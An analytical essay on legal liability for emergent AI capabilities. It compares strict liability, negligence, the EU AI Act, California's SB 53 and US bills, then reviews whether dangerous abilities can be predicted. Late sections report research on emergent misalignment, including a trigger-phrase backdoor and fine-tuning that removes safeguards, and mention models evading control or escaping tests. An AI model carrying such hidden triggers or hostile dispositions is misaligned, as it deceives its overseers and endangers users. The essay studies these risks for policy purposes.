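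The clause is unclear in other ways. It covers a "high-capability AI model", but the drafters never define the term. It also leaves open whether the harm must be foreseeable when the developer publishes the weights or when the harm occurs. Researchers may learn a lot about a model in five years, so the choice of date could decide a case.

### Careful developers and useful models

Under strict liability, a careful developer and a careless one would owe the same amount after the same accident, which critics consider unfair. Developers would still benefit from taking care, because careful developers should cause fewer accidents and so owe damages less often. Suppose, as in the earlier example of the hacking tests, that $3 million of testing and safeguards lowers the chance of a $500 million attack from 2% to 1%. The careful developer's expected costs are $8 million, including the testing and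 safeguards, while the careless developer's are $10 million.

The complaint that strict liability is unfair remains, since a developer that did everything right could face a bill for $500 million. But the alternative is to leave that loss with the victims.

Ramakrishnan's main objection is that strict liability would penalise developers for useful abilities. Suppose a model teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to break into someone's crypto wallet. It seems absurd to make the developer pay just because its model taught well. A developer that had to pay for every overdose might also train its model to refuse reasonable questions about medicines. Weil answers that governments should subsidise beneficial AI directly. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not change how a developer handles a particular question, because the developer could keep the money and still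 have the model refuse.

Ramakrishnan has the stronger argument here, but the examples mainly count against applying strict liability to every kind of harm. Teaching someone to program is not abnormally dangerous, and the limit in *Foster* would probably exclude the stolen cryptocurrency. Ramakrishnan accepts that the ability to design new pathogens could plausibly count as abnormally dangerous, but notes that negligence would still have to cover most injuries. That is a reason to keep both strict liability and negligence, as the ARCH Act does.

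### The three cases under strict liability

In Case A, a model passed its tests, users later brought out its hacking ability, and someone used it to attack a hospital network, killing a patient. Under section 20, the patient's family would probably lose. The harm was physical and of a known kind, but it came from a deliberate crime, and courts are reluctant to hold sellers strictly liable.

The family would have a better chance in a state that uses the older factors. In 1978 Alaska's supreme court held a company strictly liable after thieves blew up its store of explosives to hide their theft. The family could argue that a hacker's crime is just as predictable. But the judge would also have to accept that a widely useful model is as dangerous as a store of explosives, which seems unlikely at present. In England the family could not use *Rylands*, because the rule does not cover personal injury.

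One death is far below the ARCH Act's threshold of 100, so the family would instead have to show that the attack significantly disrupted critical infrastructure. The Act adopts the federal definition, which covers systems so vital that losing them would seriously damage national security, the economy, or public health and safety, and adds systems of similar importance to the state. One hospital's network probably does not qualify, but a network serving most of a state's patients might. If it did, the developer's clean test results would be no defence. Publishing the weights would not help the developer much either if the attack came within five years, because experts had long warned of AI-assisted cyberattacks.

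In Case B, a stranger fine-tuned a published model, and a user followed its dangerous advice and was injured. The common law claim would fail for much the same reason as in *Foster*, since one person's injury from bad advice is not the kind of harm that could make frontier development abnormally dangerous. The ARCH Act would not apply to a single injury. If the fine-tuned model became popular and seriously injured 500 people within a year, the original developer could be liable, because researchers have known about emergent misalignment since 2025. For a model published in 2023, the result would depend on the date at which the court judged foreseeability. The stranger would be exempt under the Act unless they were also a frontier developer, but the victims could still sue them for negligence.

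In Case C, the developer released a model after seeing a dangerous behaviour twice in 10,000 test runs. A filter costing $3 million a year would have prevented the behaviour, so reasonable care could have eliminated the risk, and a strict liability claim would fail under section 20. The victim should sue for negligence instead. If the filter cost $20 million a year, reasonable care might not require it, which would leave some risk. Even then, a judge would probably not consider a few separate injuries a year a highly significant risk.

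The ARCH Act would not help that victim either. With a million uses a day and one injury for every 10,000 occurrences of the behaviour, the model would injure about seven people a year, or about 26 at the top of the 95% confidence interval. At the observed rate, it would injure 500 people a year only if it were used nearly 70 million times a day. The developer of a model that popular would be strictly liable if the injuries were substantial, but the developer of a less popular model with the same fault would owe nothing under the Act.

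## The case for duties written into statute

The ARCH Act lists the catastrophes for which a developer must pay. Other legislators would rather list the precautions that developers must take before anyone is hurt. Under such a law, a developer knows in advance which dangers it has to look for, how thoroughly to look, and what it must report. A regulator or court then mainly has to decide whether the developer did those things, which is usually easier than deciding what a reasonable company would have foreseen.

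The main advantage of statutory duties is timing. Courts develop negligence law one injury at a time, so a developer may learn which tests it should have run only years after releasing a model. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, adds that judges and juries with no particular expertise would set the first real standards, on whatever subjects the first lawsuits raised. Statutory duties apply to every developer from the same date, and officials can enforce them before a catastrophe too costly for any developer to pay for.

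Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that the White House wants to keep AI safe through liability rather than new rules, although experts doubt that American law covers rogue agents. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, expects the policy to lead to conflicts over who pays. AI executives signed safety commitments at the White House in September 2026, but Roll Call reports that President Trump called them only "morally binding".

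### What the EU AI Act makes developers look for

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, refers to foreseeability in two important definitions. One is "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning use of an AI system outside its intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. Companies that supply high-risk systems, such as software for selecting job applicants, must assess the risks of such misuse. This requirement works well for a product with a clear purpose but badly for a general-purpose model, which has no single intended purpose.

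The Act therefore has separate rules for general-purpose models, and the strictest apply to models with "systemic risk". This is a risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. It must be able to spread at scale and have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Because the definition includes "actual" effects, an effect of an emergent capability counts once it has occurred, even if no one foresaw it.

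The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, a tenth of the figure in the ARCH Act. The European Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute, so it can include a small model with an unexpectedly dangerous ability.

Under Article 55, the developer of such a model must evaluate it with methods that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The developer must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft. Because the state of the art changes, a developer can breach Article 55 by running tests that met the standard a year earlier.

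Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But it can do so only if the developer broke the rules intentionally or negligently, so officials will still sometimes have to decide what a careful company would have done.

### The Code of Practice

Article 55 is short, and most of the detail is in a code of practice that independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. Developers that follow the code can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Others, including Meta, which declined to sign, must do so another way.

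Signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks, using what they know about the model and similar ones. Their evaluations must include open-ended testing meant to find unexpected behaviours and emergent properties. This last duty is closer to a legal duty to look for emergent capabilities than anything in Article 55.

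Signatories must also define tiers of risk and estimate when they reasonably foresee having a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. They can give the estimate as a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must explain their assumptions. This may be the most useful duty in the code in a later lawsuit. A developer that expected its models to reach a dangerous level of hacking ability by March can hardly tell a court in June that nobody could have foreseen it. If it had honestly predicted 2029 and given good reasons, the estimate would help its defence.

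### When someone else changes the model

A third party who fine-tunes a published model could in theory take over the original developer's duties. Under the Commission's guidelines from July 2025, someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but they show how the Commission intends to enforce the Act.

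Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less compute than this threshold. Suppose a developer trained a 400-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens (pieces of words). By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, or 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations in total, so a modifier would become a provider at 1.2 × 10²⁵. Fine-tuning the model on 6,000 examples of 500 tokens each takes about 7 × 10¹⁸ operations, less than a millionth of the threshold. Yet a dataset of roughly that size can cause emergent misalignment.

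Computing power is easy to measure, which makes the rule predictable, but it is a poor guide to how much a modification changes a model's behaviour. The EU's new product liability directive has a better test for this purpose, which depends on whether the change created or increased a danger.

### California and New York

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed the state's first attempt at a frontier AI law, SB 1047, in September 2024. The bill would have required developers to take reasonable care to avoid producing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties. Ball describes the bill as relying on negligence, and it would have left the courts to decide much the same question of foresight.

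SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, relies mainly on disclosure. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of the following:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
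- carried out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

A frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework explaining how it assesses whether its models have capabilities that could pose such a risk. When it releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its assessments. It must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

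Because "foreseeable" is part of the definition, a developer has no duty under SB 53 to plan for a danger that nobody could have anticipated. The drafters did not specify who must be able to foresee the risk. A court would probably apply an objective test, since otherwise a developer that investigated risks less would have fewer duties. More importantly, the developer must record its view of the danger in advance, so a court need not reconstruct that view after an accident.

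SB 53 is clearer than the AI Act about unreleased models. It requires a large developer's framework to cover catastrophic risks from the internal use of its models. Article 55 of the AI Act covers risks from a model's development, but Article 2 excludes testing and development before a model reaches the market. A developer whose agents escaped from a test could rely on that exclusion, at least if the agents were running on an unreleased model.

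New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's law. Legislators had originally passed a ban on releasing any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, instead requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours. The original version would have been stricter, but regulators and courts would have had to decide which risks were unreasonable.

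### Bills that treat an unexpected skill as part of the design

Members of Congress and several state legislatures have proposed another kind of statute, which would give injured people a claim and define what they must prove. The most detailed federal proposal is the *AI LEAD Act*, which Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced in September 2025. It treats AI systems as products and defines their design to include "unexpected skills or behaviors". A developer therefore could not argue that an emergent capability fell outside its design because nobody had intended it.

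Foreseeability would still matter under most of the bill. Its rules on design and warnings largely follow the American Law Institute's 1998 restatement, so the injured person would usually have to prove that the risk was foreseeable.

The bill also has a strict liability provision, in which foreseeability applies to the use of the product rather than the harm. A developer is liable, however careful it was, for a defective and unreasonably dangerous product if someone used or misused the product in a reasonably foreseeable manner. Someone who asks a chatbot about medicines is using it foreseeably, even if nobody could have foreseen the dangerous answer. Claimants would prefer this provision, and it could make the more demanding rules on design and warnings almost irrelevant. Courts might prevent that by interpreting "defective" narrowly.

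Bills in three states use nearly the same definition of design: the Vermont General Assembly's *H.792* (2026), the Maryland General Assembly's *House Bill 712* (2026), and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Product Liability Act* (2026). As introduced, all three require the claimant to show that the developer knew or reasonably should have known of the danger. None has the federal bill's strict liability provision, so an emergent capability could be part of the design without making the developer liable. Under the Maryland bill, however, a developer could not avoid liability by showing that its system caused the harm autonomously.

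The state bills also show how easily a drafting mistake can alter a statutory duty. All three require a claimant to prove that the developer "accounted for" foreseeable unintended uses, when the drafters presumably meant that it failed to. The Illinois bill also joins its three grounds of liability with "and", which, read literally, requires a claimant to prove all three: a careless design, a careless warning and a broken warranty. Judges can often correct such mistakes, but only by bringing back the uncertainty that a statute is supposed to remove.

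### Hacking, duties of care and the state of the federal bills

Hawley first said that a separate bill on AI agents would make developers liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. The bill he has since introduced with the Democrat Chris Murphy appears to go further. According to the Taiwanese news report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), it would amend the main federal law against hacking. A developer would be liable if it lacked reasonable safeguards and knew, or should have known, that its agent was capable of hacking.

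That standard requires constructive knowledge of a capability, not of a particular harm, which makes the claimant's task much easier. A developer would not need to have foreseen an attack on a hospital if it should have known that its agent could carry one out. But Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* that the bill would impose criminal as well as civil liability. A should-have-known standard is reasonable for compensation but harsh for imprisonment, since serious crimes usually require intent or at least recklessness.

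Other proposals are less developed. Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act, a draft from October, would make it easier for third parties to sue developers when AI agents injure them (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). On the same day, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a framework for catastrophic risks (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). Reuters reported in September that senators were debating a federal duty of care, under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (*US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). This would apply the negligence standard before an injury and require the developer to produce the evidence.

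Another federal draft could remove some state duties. In June, Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte proposed requiring large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that the draft would also stop states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years. This would probably include SB 53 and the RAISE Act. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) thought the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

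None of these federal proposals appears to have become law by early December 2026. The AI LEAD Act went to the Senate Judiciary Committee the day it was introduced, and in August PolicyRisk's bill-tracking page, *AI LEAD Act*, still listed it only as introduced. Any bill that Congress has not passed when its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

### Ball's case for safe harbours

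Developers who must follow detailed rules will want something in return, and a safe harbour is the obvious offer. Ball argues that without one, liability for a general-purpose technology has no natural limit. A railway can injure people in fairly few ways, but people use intelligence in everything they do, so it is hard to name a harm that an AI developer could not have foreseen. Ball imagines a world of apes in which one finds a spring whose water gives human intelligence, and asks whether the seller of the water should be liable forever for everything its drinkers do with that intelligence.

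The argument is strongest for open weights. A developer that hosts a model can always add more safeguards than one that publishes the weights, so a claimant suing an open-weights developer can always point to a precaution it did not take. Ball concludes that any liability rule would amount to strict liability for open models.

But a developer is negligent only if it could foresee a harm and failed to take a precaution whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. Keeping the weights private is one possible precaution, and its drawbacks include everything that researchers and small companies would lose without them. A court that properly considered those losses could find the release reasonable. Ball's fear is justified only if courts fail to consider them properly, which is possible, since the victim is in the courtroom and most of the people who benefit from the release are not.

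Ball also compares AI developers with electricity and telephone companies, which aren't liable when criminals use their services. But an electricity company can't tell whether a customer is using its power to run a hospital or commit fraud, while a developer that hosts its model can train it to refuse dangerous requests and monitor how people use it. The comparison works better for a developer that has published its model's weights, because it can no longer do either.

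Ball's practical complaints about litigation are harder to answer. Only about half the compensation in American tort cases reaches victims, compared with an estimated 85% under the federal scheme for vaccine injuries. Claimants also tend to sue whoever has the most money, so if a small company carelessly builds a product on a large developer's model, the large developer is the more attractive defendant.

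### Private regulators and published reports

Under Ball's alternative, a government commission would license several private regulators to write safety standards and audit developers every year. Developers could choose whether to join. Certified developers would be protected from tort claims over users' misuse of their models, unless the developers had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. They would remain liable if a model escaped during testing and injured someone. The commission could revoke a negligent regulator's licence, and all that regulator's clients would then lose their protection. This is meant to discourage developers from choosing the most lenient regulator.

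Private bodies could update their tests faster than a legislature could amend a statute, which suits a field where new models bring new capabilities. But a victim of misuse could no longer win by showing only an ordinary failure of care. Ball has also discussed dividing these losses by contract in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, where a reader objects that an injured bystander has no contract with the developer. Someone still has to bear the loss, and the developer could have prevented it more easily than the victim. That objection applies equally to the safe harbour. Ball suggests possible limits, such as giving full protection only for incidents that cause less than $500 million of property damage.

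The state product liability bills offer weaker protection. Under the Vermont bill, a court would presume that a product was not defective if the developer had tested and audited it in line with industry best practice, mitigated foreseeable risks as far as possible, disclosed them, and kept records, including adversarial testing results. The claimant could still rebut the presumption. The Illinois bill has a similar rule, but its wording, perhaps by mistake, protects companies that deploy AI systems instead of those that develop them.

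Another 2026 Illinois bill, SB 3444, would protect developers in return for much less. If a frontier model contributed to at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or to $1 billion of property damage, its developer would not be liable as long as it had published a safety protocol and transparency reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. The ARCH Act would impose strict liability for harm of a similar scale.

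The rebuttable presumption is the most defensible of these approaches. It rewards a developer for testing but still lets the victim show that the tests were poor. If a developer only has to publish a protocol to be protected, even a poor protocol can be enough.

### Dangers missing from the list

Critics object that legislators can list only the dangers they already know about, while an emergent capability may be one that nobody has thought of. A list of required tests written in 2023, for example, would not have included one for emergent misalignment. A developer might also test carefully for the listed dangers, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, and ignore everything else.

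The objection is strong against SB 53, whose definition of catastrophic risk is a closed list apart from the broad category of models that evade control. If a chatbot persuaded thousands of people to stop taking their medicines, the resulting deaths would fall outside the definition, partly because they would not come from a single incident.

The objection that statutes miss dangers they don't list is weaker against the EU's Code of Practice, since signatories have to look for risks beyond the four it names and test for unexpected behaviour. But nobody can search for every danger, so the Commission will have to decide how much open-ended testing is enough, which is close to asking what a reasonable developer would have done. Legislators can reduce disputes about what developers should have foreseen, but they can't avoid them unless they leave unlisted dangers unregulated.

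### When compliance replaces care

Developers may also do only what the statute requires. A company that has passed every compulsory test has less reason to investigate a strange result that the tests don't cover, especially if compliance protects it from being sued.

Statutory duties are most worrying when compliance gives developers a complete safe harbour from liability. Under the AI LEAD Act, a product that breaches an applicable safety statute is automatically defective with respect to the risks the statute was meant to reduce, but compliance is only evidence that the court may consider. SB 53 and the EU AI Act do not shield compliant developers from ordinary claims either. A developer could follow its published framework fully and still be negligent if it ignored an obvious warning.

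Minimum duties can also raise the standard of care. If most developers have to run open-ended tests, a court will find it easier to conclude that a reasonable developer runs them. A claimant could then use the Code of Practice as evidence of what a company outside the EU should have done.

### The three cases under the EU AI Act and SB 53

Neither law gives an injured person the right to sue for damages, so the questions in each case are whether the developer broke a rule and what officials could do about it. We assume each developer's model is large enough for both laws to apply.

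In Case A, the developer's tests missed a hacking ability, users later elicited it with new tools, and an attack on a hospital killed a patient. Cyberattacks are one of the four risks that signatories of the EU code must assess. The developer complied with Article 55 at the time of release if its elicitation was at least state-of-the-art and matched what a realistic attacker could have done. If its testers used only simple prompts, it probably did not comply, and the Commission could fine it. The developer's duties continue after release, so it could be in breach if it ignored users' reports of the new ability. Under the code, it must report the death within ten days of learning that its model was involved.

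A fine would not compensate the patient's family, but a breach of Article 55 could help them prove a defect under the new product liability directive. They would have to persuade the court that the article is a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage, which is plausible but unsettled.

SB 53 would probably not help them. One death is far below the threshold, and a person directed the attack, so the model did not act without meaningful human oversight. The developer would not have to report the incident. It could face a penalty if it had promised particular hacking tests in its published framework and then skipped them, but the penalty would be at most $1 million and would go to the state.

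In Case B, a stranger fine-tuned a published model on narrow data, and a user followed its dangerous advice. The stranger used far too little computing power to become the provider of a new general-purpose model under the Commission's guidelines. The original developer keeps its duties because the AI Act does not exempt open models with systemic risk from Article 55. A careful assessment should now consider how fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour. But one injury from bad advice is not a systemic risk, so the developer probably broke no rule. SB 53 does not cover the injury either, and the stranger is not a frontier developer. The user would have to rely on negligence or product liability.

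In Case C, the developer saw a dangerous behaviour twice in 10,000 test runs and released the model anyway. The result depends on what the behaviour was. If the model gave useful instructions for a biological weapon, a signatory of the EU code would have to assess how serious the risk was, allow a margin for uncertainty, and release the model only if it judged the remaining risk acceptable. Two sightings would be a strong reason to run more tests before release. If the behaviour instead caused about seven separate injuries a year, as in the earlier calculation, it would probably not count as a systemic risk, and Article 55 would not require the developer to fix it.

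Under SB 53, the developer could release the model even if the behaviour involved biological weapons, provided it followed its own framework. It would have to publish a summary of its risk assessment, and it would break the law if it made a materially false or misleading statement about the danger. SB 1047 would have gone further, because releasing such a model without an adequate safeguard could have counted as a failure to take reasonable care.

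## Can dangerous capabilities be predicted?

Most of the rules described so far favour a developer if nobody could have predicted the danger. A negligence claim fails, the development-risk defence succeeds, and even strict liability under section 20 of the *Restatement (Third)* requires a foreseeable risk. How often this helps developers depends on how well anyone can predict a model's abilities before training it, which scientists have disagreed about since at least 2022.

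They agree that developers can usually predict pretraining loss. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), and its loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. As developers use more computing power, loss falls along a smooth curve known as a scaling law. Wei and colleagues note that such curves span more than seven orders of magnitude. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power.

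Loss is an average over all kinds of text, so a developer that can predict its next model's loss to two decimal places still has to work out whether the model will be able to break into a hospital network.

### Sudden jumps and all-or-nothing scoring

Wei and colleagues collected dozens of abilities that had shown little sign of emerging in small models. One was measured by a test called Word in Context, in which the model must judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than guessing even at its largest size, 175 billion parameters. Its developers thought the architecture or the training objective might be responsible, and suggested trying a different design. Google then trained PaLM, which had 540 billion parameters and broadly the same kind of architecture as GPT-3. PaLM scored well above chance, so even GPT-3's own developers had misjudged what the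 test required.

Results from small models can even be the opposite of those from large ones. In one experiment that Wei and colleagues describe, fine-tuning on written instructions made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks but improved a model with roughly 100 billion.

Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the jumps in ability come from the way researchers score the answers. An exact-match test gives no credit for a sum with one wrong digit, so a model can improve for a long time and still score zero. When they rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how far each answer was from the correct one, the improvement became much smoother. They also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities reported in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two scoring rules,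 exact match and a multiple-choice grade.

Suppose a cyberattack takes 20 steps and a mistake at any step ends it. If a model gets each step right 80% of the time, and the steps are independent, it completes the attack about 1% of the time (0.80²⁰). At 85% per step it completes about 4% of attacks, at 90% about 12%, and at 95% about 36%. A gradual rise of 15 percentage points in accuracy per step makes the model about 31 times as likely to complete the attack.

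A developer that counted only completed attacks could easily miss the early part of this trend. If it ran the weakest model ten times, it would have an 89% chance of seeing no completed attack. By scoring each step, it could have anticipated the improvement. That helps a claimant who says the developer should have known. But an attacker needs to complete the whole attack, so the jump in danger is real even if the underlying skill improved gradually.

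Schaeffer and colleagues accepted that some discontinuities might be real and not effects of scoring, according to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025). Wei and colleagues had already found hidden improvement in small models on six tasks, but they could not use it to predict the model size at which the ability would become visible.

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) tested the scoring explanation in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They gave models two broad multiple-choice exams, one in English and one in Chinese, at several points in training. They scored the answers by accuracy, by the probability the model gave to the correct answer, and by the Brier score, which measures the squared error across the probabilities for all the options. On all three measures, performance began to improve only after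 pretraining loss fell below a certain level. Since two of the measures give partial credit, all-or-nothing scoring cannot be the cause of this threshold.

Chance may also affect which abilities a model develops. According to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, models that differ only in the random numbers used to start their training can fall into two groups, one with an ability and one without it. In such cases, even a perfect theory would give the developer only the probability that a model will have the ability.

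### From loss to a particular skill

If abilities appear at particular levels of loss, developers who can predict loss might also be able to predict abilities. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) examined how often this works by reanalysing existing results for 46 standard tests. In the predictable cases, a model's score y roughly follows the curve y = ae^(cx) + b, where x measures how badly the model predicts unseen text, and a, b and c are constants that researchers estimate from smaller models.

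Only 18 of the 46 tests (39%) behaved this way. On others, scores got worse as the models improved, rose and then fell, stayed flat and then rose sharply, varied too much to show a clear curve, or showed no trend. A test that was predictable in one laboratory could also be unpredictable in another. Two research projects had ten tests in common, and three of these showed different trends in each project. One of the three, a test of common sense, followed a clean curve in one project but not in the other, where the researchers had offered the models fewer answer choices, among other differences.

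The 39% figure comes from tests of skills such as reading and general knowledge, not hacking, so it doesn't measure the share of dangerous capabilities that developers can predict. Lourie and colleagues also describe the unreliability as a feature of current practice, which better methods might overcome. Their findings show that a developer needs evidence about the particular skill before it can rely on a forecast. A claimant needs the same evidence before arguing that the developer could have made one.

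Average scores across many tests are easier to forecast than scores on individual tests, according to *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024). This is partly because a model's score on a multiple-choice test depends on the probability it gives to each wrong answer as well as to the right one, so a forecaster has to predict all of these probabilities.

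More recent work is somewhat more encouraging for developers that study their own models. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reviews evidence that models trained on the same data to the same pretraining loss have the same capabilities, even if they differ in size or architecture. It also reports that carefully chosen scoring reduces irregular results but does not eliminate them. A developer can therefore learn most from its own earlier models, but less if it has since changed the training data, as developers often do between generations. Prediction is harder for outsiders who do not know what data the developer used.

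Fine-tuning small models offers another kind of early warning. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Charlie Snell and colleagues trained small models on examples of a task the models could not yet do. The ability appeared in smaller models than it otherwise would have, and the more examples they used, the smaller the models in which it appeared. They used this shift to estimate how large a model would have to be to show the ability without fine-tuning. In some cases, they correctly predicted whether a model trained with up to four times as much computing power would have it. At the time, developers were increasing the computing power used to train their largest models roughly fourfold each year.

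However, the developer has to choose the skill first and find suitable examples. A developer can use the method to estimate when a model will probably learn to write exploits, but only if it already suspects that the model might learn this.

### What loss cannot forecast

Pretraining loss also does not reflect what a model learns after pretraining. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss can forecast how strong a model will be at the end of pretraining, but does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 for general capability. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity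 As Measure of Intelligence*, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses, though OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Anyone forecasting from loss alone would have missed nearly all the progress between them.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, still thinks loss is one of the best measures available. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from one general process, learning to predict a very large body of data, rather than from techniques aimed at particular abilities. If so, an emergent capability is an ordinary result of training, not a malfunction.

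Pachocki's figures use log-perplexity, which is equivalent to loss. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists values of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics. If the logarithms are natural, GPT-3.5 gave the correct next token a geometric mean probability of about 37%, and the mathematics model gave it about 47%. This modest-looking difference separates the first ChatGPT from a model that could solve problems mathematicians had worked on for years.

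Mowshowitz quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki expects more "transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70. According to the Chinese news report *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线* (杨, 2026), some of these would be abilities that nobody yet has tests for. Pachocki's forecast is fairly precise about when something will happen, but a developer cannot learn from it which danger to look for.

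### Fine-tuning and emergent misalignment

A model can change abruptly without getting larger. In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported an example they called emergent misalignment. After they fine-tuned GPT-4o on only 6,000 examples of insecure code, the model sometimes answered unrelated questions by saying that AI should enslave humans.

In another experiment, the training examples contained flawed code only when the user's request included a trigger phrase. The resulting model seemed misaligned when a prompt contained the phrase and well behaved otherwise. A developer could therefore know about emergent misalignment in general and still see no sign of it in their own model.

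There is unusually direct evidence of what experts expected before this work. The team gave other researchers a list of possible experimental results, including the real ones, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers found the real results highly surprising. Courts rarely have evidence this good, because they normally have to work out after an accident what experts thought before it.

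A claimant could cite earlier research on fine-tuning, but a developer who had read only that work would probably have tested for a different problem from the one Betley's team found. In October 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed that fine-tuning a model on as few as ten harmful examples could remove its safeguards, and that even harmless data could weaken them. From then on, a developer could foresee that a fine-tuned copy of its model might obey more harmful requests. Betley's team compared a model fine-tuned to obey such requests with its own model, which was fine-tuned on insecure code. The insecure-code model still refused many harmful requests, but gave hostile answers to innocent questions more often.

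Later researchers made the effect easier to anticipate. In June 2025, Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues produced it by training models, some as small as half a billion parameters, on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports advice. A team at OpenAI found a pattern of internal activity that helped control the behaviour and called it a "toxic persona". In some cases the pattern became stronger before ordinary tests detected any misalignment. Researchers working with Anthropic then measured similar patterns in training data and showed that they could often predict, before any training, how a dataset would change a model's character.

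The publication of research on emergent misalignment made it foreseeable as a kind of danger, although a small company that released a model a month later might reasonably not have heard of it. It is still much harder to predict whether a particular model will be affected, since most of the models in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* did not show the effect consistently. A developer that publishes its weights can test how susceptible its model is, but it cannot examine a dataset that someone else has not yet assembled. The person fine-tuning the model can examine that data, and so is better able to predict the result.

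### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and restricted access to it because of its hacking ability. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes it as a general-purpose language model that found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic said it had not trained the model specifically to do this, and that the ability came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently.

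Only Anthropic has the training records needed to confirm this explanation, but it is plausible. A model that learns to repair memory errors in software also learns to recognise them, which an attacker needs to do too. This makes the result less surprising, since any developer that trains a model to be an excellent programmer should suspect that it's also learning to hack.

An emergent capability, as defined here, must also be one that earlier models did not clearly show. Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities only partly meet this condition. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, distinguishes between finding a flaw and developing an exploit, a way to take advantage of the flaw. Earlier models could rarely develop exploits that let an attacker run any code on the target, whereas Mythos Preview often could. Exploit development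 is therefore a reasonable example of an emergent capability.

Finding software flaws is a weaker example. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities on record rose to 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic was also providing up to $100 million of credits for the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much funding. Mythos Preview found only one minor vulnerability in curl, a widely used program that its maintainers had already checked with several AI tools. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's main advantages were fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws mattered.

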